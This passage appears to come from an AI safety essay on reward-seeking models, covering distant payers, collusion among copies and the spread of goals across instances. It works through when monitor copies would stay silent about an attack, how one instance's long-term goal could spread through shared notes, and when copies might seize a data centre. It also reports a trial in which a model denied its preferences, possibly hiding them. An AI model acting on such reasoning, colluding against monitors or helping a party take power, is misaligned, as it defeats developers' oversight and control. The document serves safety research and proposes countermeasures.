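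One reader objected that the second plan would appeal only to a model that valued reward itself. A model that had learned to avoid hurting people, for example, wouldn't care whether someone later changed a number. Cotra replied that the model might instead value something that reward leads to, such as having more copies of itself. The reader accepted that late corrections could teach a model to care about the long term, but not that its long-term aim would be bad for people, since it might want them to be happy over a longer period.

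If an episode's score can be corrected long afterwards, a model that seeks reward only for its own episode may care about an event ten years away that could change today's score. It still doesn't care about the scores of other episodes, so its copies can all plan for the distant future while remaining indifferent to each other.

### One payer for many copies

Someone other than the developers may change the score. Mallen discusses this problem in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). As Redwood Research summarises the argument, whoever ends up in power will probably spend at least a little on rewarding AIs for their past behaviour, because doing so is very cheap. Those in power could find the records of the AIs that helped and give them high scores. They could also simulate an AI's present situation and reward the simulated AIs for helping, which would give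 a reason to help to any AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation.

This can happen without anyone contacting the AI, since it can infer that someone may later reward it. If it expects someone other than the developers to control these rewards, it may help that party take power. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain, and expects the effect to be strongest in high-stakes work, where many parties would want to influence the AI's decision.

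*Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* uses "remote-influenceability" to mean a reward-seeker's responsiveness to a distant party that can credibly advance its reward. It argues that a secret loyalty, a hidden allegiance to some party, probably makes a capable reward-seeker easier to influence in this way, and that removing the loyalty may not undo the effect.

When a single party gives out the rewards, copies that are indifferent to each other can share an interest in that party's success, but only in that. Their attitude toward each other's rewards depends on whom the party rewards.

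| What the payer promises | Own-episode copies that expect to qualify |
|---|---|
| A full reward for each copy that helped | All want the payer to win, and don't care who else gets a reward |
| A full reward for every copy, whether or not it helped | All want the payer to win, but each would rather the others took the risks |
| A fixed amount, shared among the copies that helped | All want the payer to win, but they are rivals over the shares |
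| Different payers for different copies, only one of whom can win | Copies with different payers are rivals |

The copies may also need to trust each other. Suppose the developers give each monitor 0.8 as soon as it reports an attack, while the payer promises 1.0, after it has won, to each monitor that stays silent. If the other monitors report, the payer has a 5% chance of winning, and if they stay silent, it has a 90% chance. A monitor that thinks the others will stay silent with probability x should join them only if

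0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) > 0.8

so x must be above about 0.88. This is like the choice between the two data formats, in which each copy does best to match the others. Copies that are sure they will all choose alike can compare 0.9 with 0.8 directly, and they stay silent.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a similar effect in agents that care only about the current time step. Pressing a button gives an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from the agent at the next step. If all the agents reason alike, each is 9 points better off when none of them presses the button, because each gives up 1 point but avoids losing 10. Copies' indifference to each other therefore offers less protection if they expect each other to make the same choice.

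On the type reading, whoever offers the reward doesn't need to track which copies helped. If they promise to run a million high-scoring episodes within the copies' scope, every copy wants them to win, including those that did nothing.

Copies may also expect the developers to reward good work later, which would give the copies a common interest in keeping the developers in control. Redwood Research also suggests training models to respond only to developers' incentives. In one version, developers train copies in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people, and release only the copy trained on the developers' rewards.

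### How the reading can change during use

The absence of reward may also change what the model wants. Redwood Research imagines a model that has always wanted a high reward and then finds striking evidence that none is available. It might fall back on other motives, or it might think about what it should want, with unpredictable results. An instance could also gain a new goal from an unusually ambitious assignment, or from trying to hide a mistake if each cover-up gave it more to hide.

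The new goal may need to arise only once. If one instance in 100,000 develops an ambitious goal and a company runs a million instances, about ten will develop it on average, and the chance that none will is about 0.005%. Like a model that cares about later episodes, an instance with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others through shared notes, memory files, chat channels or code. Redwood Research therefore expects long-term goals to have an advantage over a wish for present reward. Its example of a trait spreading among instances is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

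Whether a goal spreads depends partly on how many instances read each note. If 50 instances read each note and 4% of them adopt the goal and write notes of their own, each convert produces two more on average, and the tenth round has over a thousand new converts. If only 20 instances read each note, each convert produces 0.8 on average, and the spread dies out after reaching about five instances, including the first. This is a reason to limit shared memory even when the model seemed safe at release. Redwood Research recommends repeating alignment tests throughout a model's use. It also proposes an exercise in which a team plays the misaligned AI, controls only a small share of the instances' actions, and has to cause a failure elsewhere.

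The effect on the copies' relationship depends on what spreads and how far.

| Change during use | Effect on copies that were indifferent |
|---|---|
| All copies come to count each other's reward | Aligned |
| All copies adopt the same long-term goal | Aligned |
| Copies adopt different long-term goals that need the same resources | Rivals |
| Only some copies come to count the others' reward | Those copies help the rest, which don't help in return |
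| All copies decide to look further ahead for their own rewards | Still indifferent, unless they share a payer |

In the fourth row's case, a change could be hard to notice. If B now wants reward for every copy while A still wants only its own, B helps A but A doesn't help B. A developer who looked only at A would conclude that the copies were still indifferent to each other's reward.

Continued training can counteract such changes. Redwood Research expects models that are still in training to drift less, because their actions have to keep scoring well. They also have less reason to wonder what they want, since there is still a reward to seek. Training also discourages the type reading if it includes separately scored episodes that affect each other.

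This counter-pressure is weakest when the change is new, because training acts slowly on rare patterns. A persuasive note could reach thousands of instances between two updates. An ambitious model could also score well most of the time and act on its goal only when unlikely to get caught. Continued training can even align indifferent copies with one another, if it leads them to treat the whole deployment as one episode.

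### What it would take to satisfy each reading

In March 2026, Mallen argued that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. A good person can want food, but someone who can eat only by stealing will probably steal. Likewise, a model that can get its reward by cooperating has less reason to take it by force.

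Mallen imagines a model that wants a training update computed with a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether anyone uses the resulting weights. Its developers could compute the update after each task, discard the new weights and add a small bonus for good work. Computing updates for all of the model's outputs would raise the cost of running it by about 70%. A model that wants only a high number in a log would cost almost nothing to satisfy.

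To find out how much is enough, the developers offer the model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble on the best outcome it could get, and see how large the sure payment must be before the model takes it. This works best if the model cares about each task's payment separately, as an own-episode seeker does. In a small trial, Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 money for charity or a 90% chance of something cheap that it wanted. The model generally denied having such preferences. That might be true, or the model might have believed that admitting to them was unwelcome.

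The cost depends on the reading.

| Reading | What would satisfy it | Does paying one instance satisfy the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-episode | A high reward for each instance | No |
| Type, average reward | A high reward for every episode in the scope | Only slightly, through the average |
| Type, total reward | Nothing, if more episodes are always possible | It adds to the total they all want, but they still want more |
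| Update, own actions reinforced | An update for each instance, on discarded weights if the model accepts that | No |
| Update, influence after release | Continued use of the pattern | Yes, if they share the pattern and a limited role is enough |

Own-episode copies are the easiest to deal with. The developers must reward each one, but each reward takes little to provide and gives that copy something to lose. If a copy is offered a reward of 0.9 and is 95% sure that the developers will give it, its expected reward for cooperating is 0.855. It would try to seize control for a reward of 1.0 only if its chance of success were above 85.5%. The developers should give the reward at the end of the task, because a copy that already had it would have nothing to lose by trying to seize control.

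A copy that wants the highest total is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a million copies get 0.9 each for cooperating, for a total of 900,000, and that seizing a data centre would allow ten billion episodes with a reward of 1 each. Even if failure would reduce the total to zero, the attempt raises the expected total if its chance of success is above 0.009%. Penalizing individual copies does little to deter a copy that wants the total, because if the developers catch it cheating, it loses only 0.9 out of 900,000, whereas an own-episode copy would lose everything it wanted.

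Influence-seekers fall in between. One that is content to review code alongside other AIs may be easy to satisfy, but one that wants the most important work may demand a role that the developers can't safely give it. Redwood Research suggests offering some of these models a "retirement package", in which a model could do as it liked with its weights in an isolated data centre. A satisfied influence-seeker might also begin to look further ahead, because once it could gain little more in the near term, a slight interest in its long-term influence would have more effect on what it did.

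Other motives can likewise become more important once a model has enough reward. Mallen gives the example of a model that is 90% motivated by reward and 10% by long-term power. With its desire for reward satisfied, the model makes most of its choices in pursuit of power, although it would still be careful not to get caught and lose its reward. If all the copies want power for the same long-term goal, giving each of them enough reward could turn indifferent copies into allies against the developers. They would instead cooperate on the customer's work if their remaining motive were to do it well.
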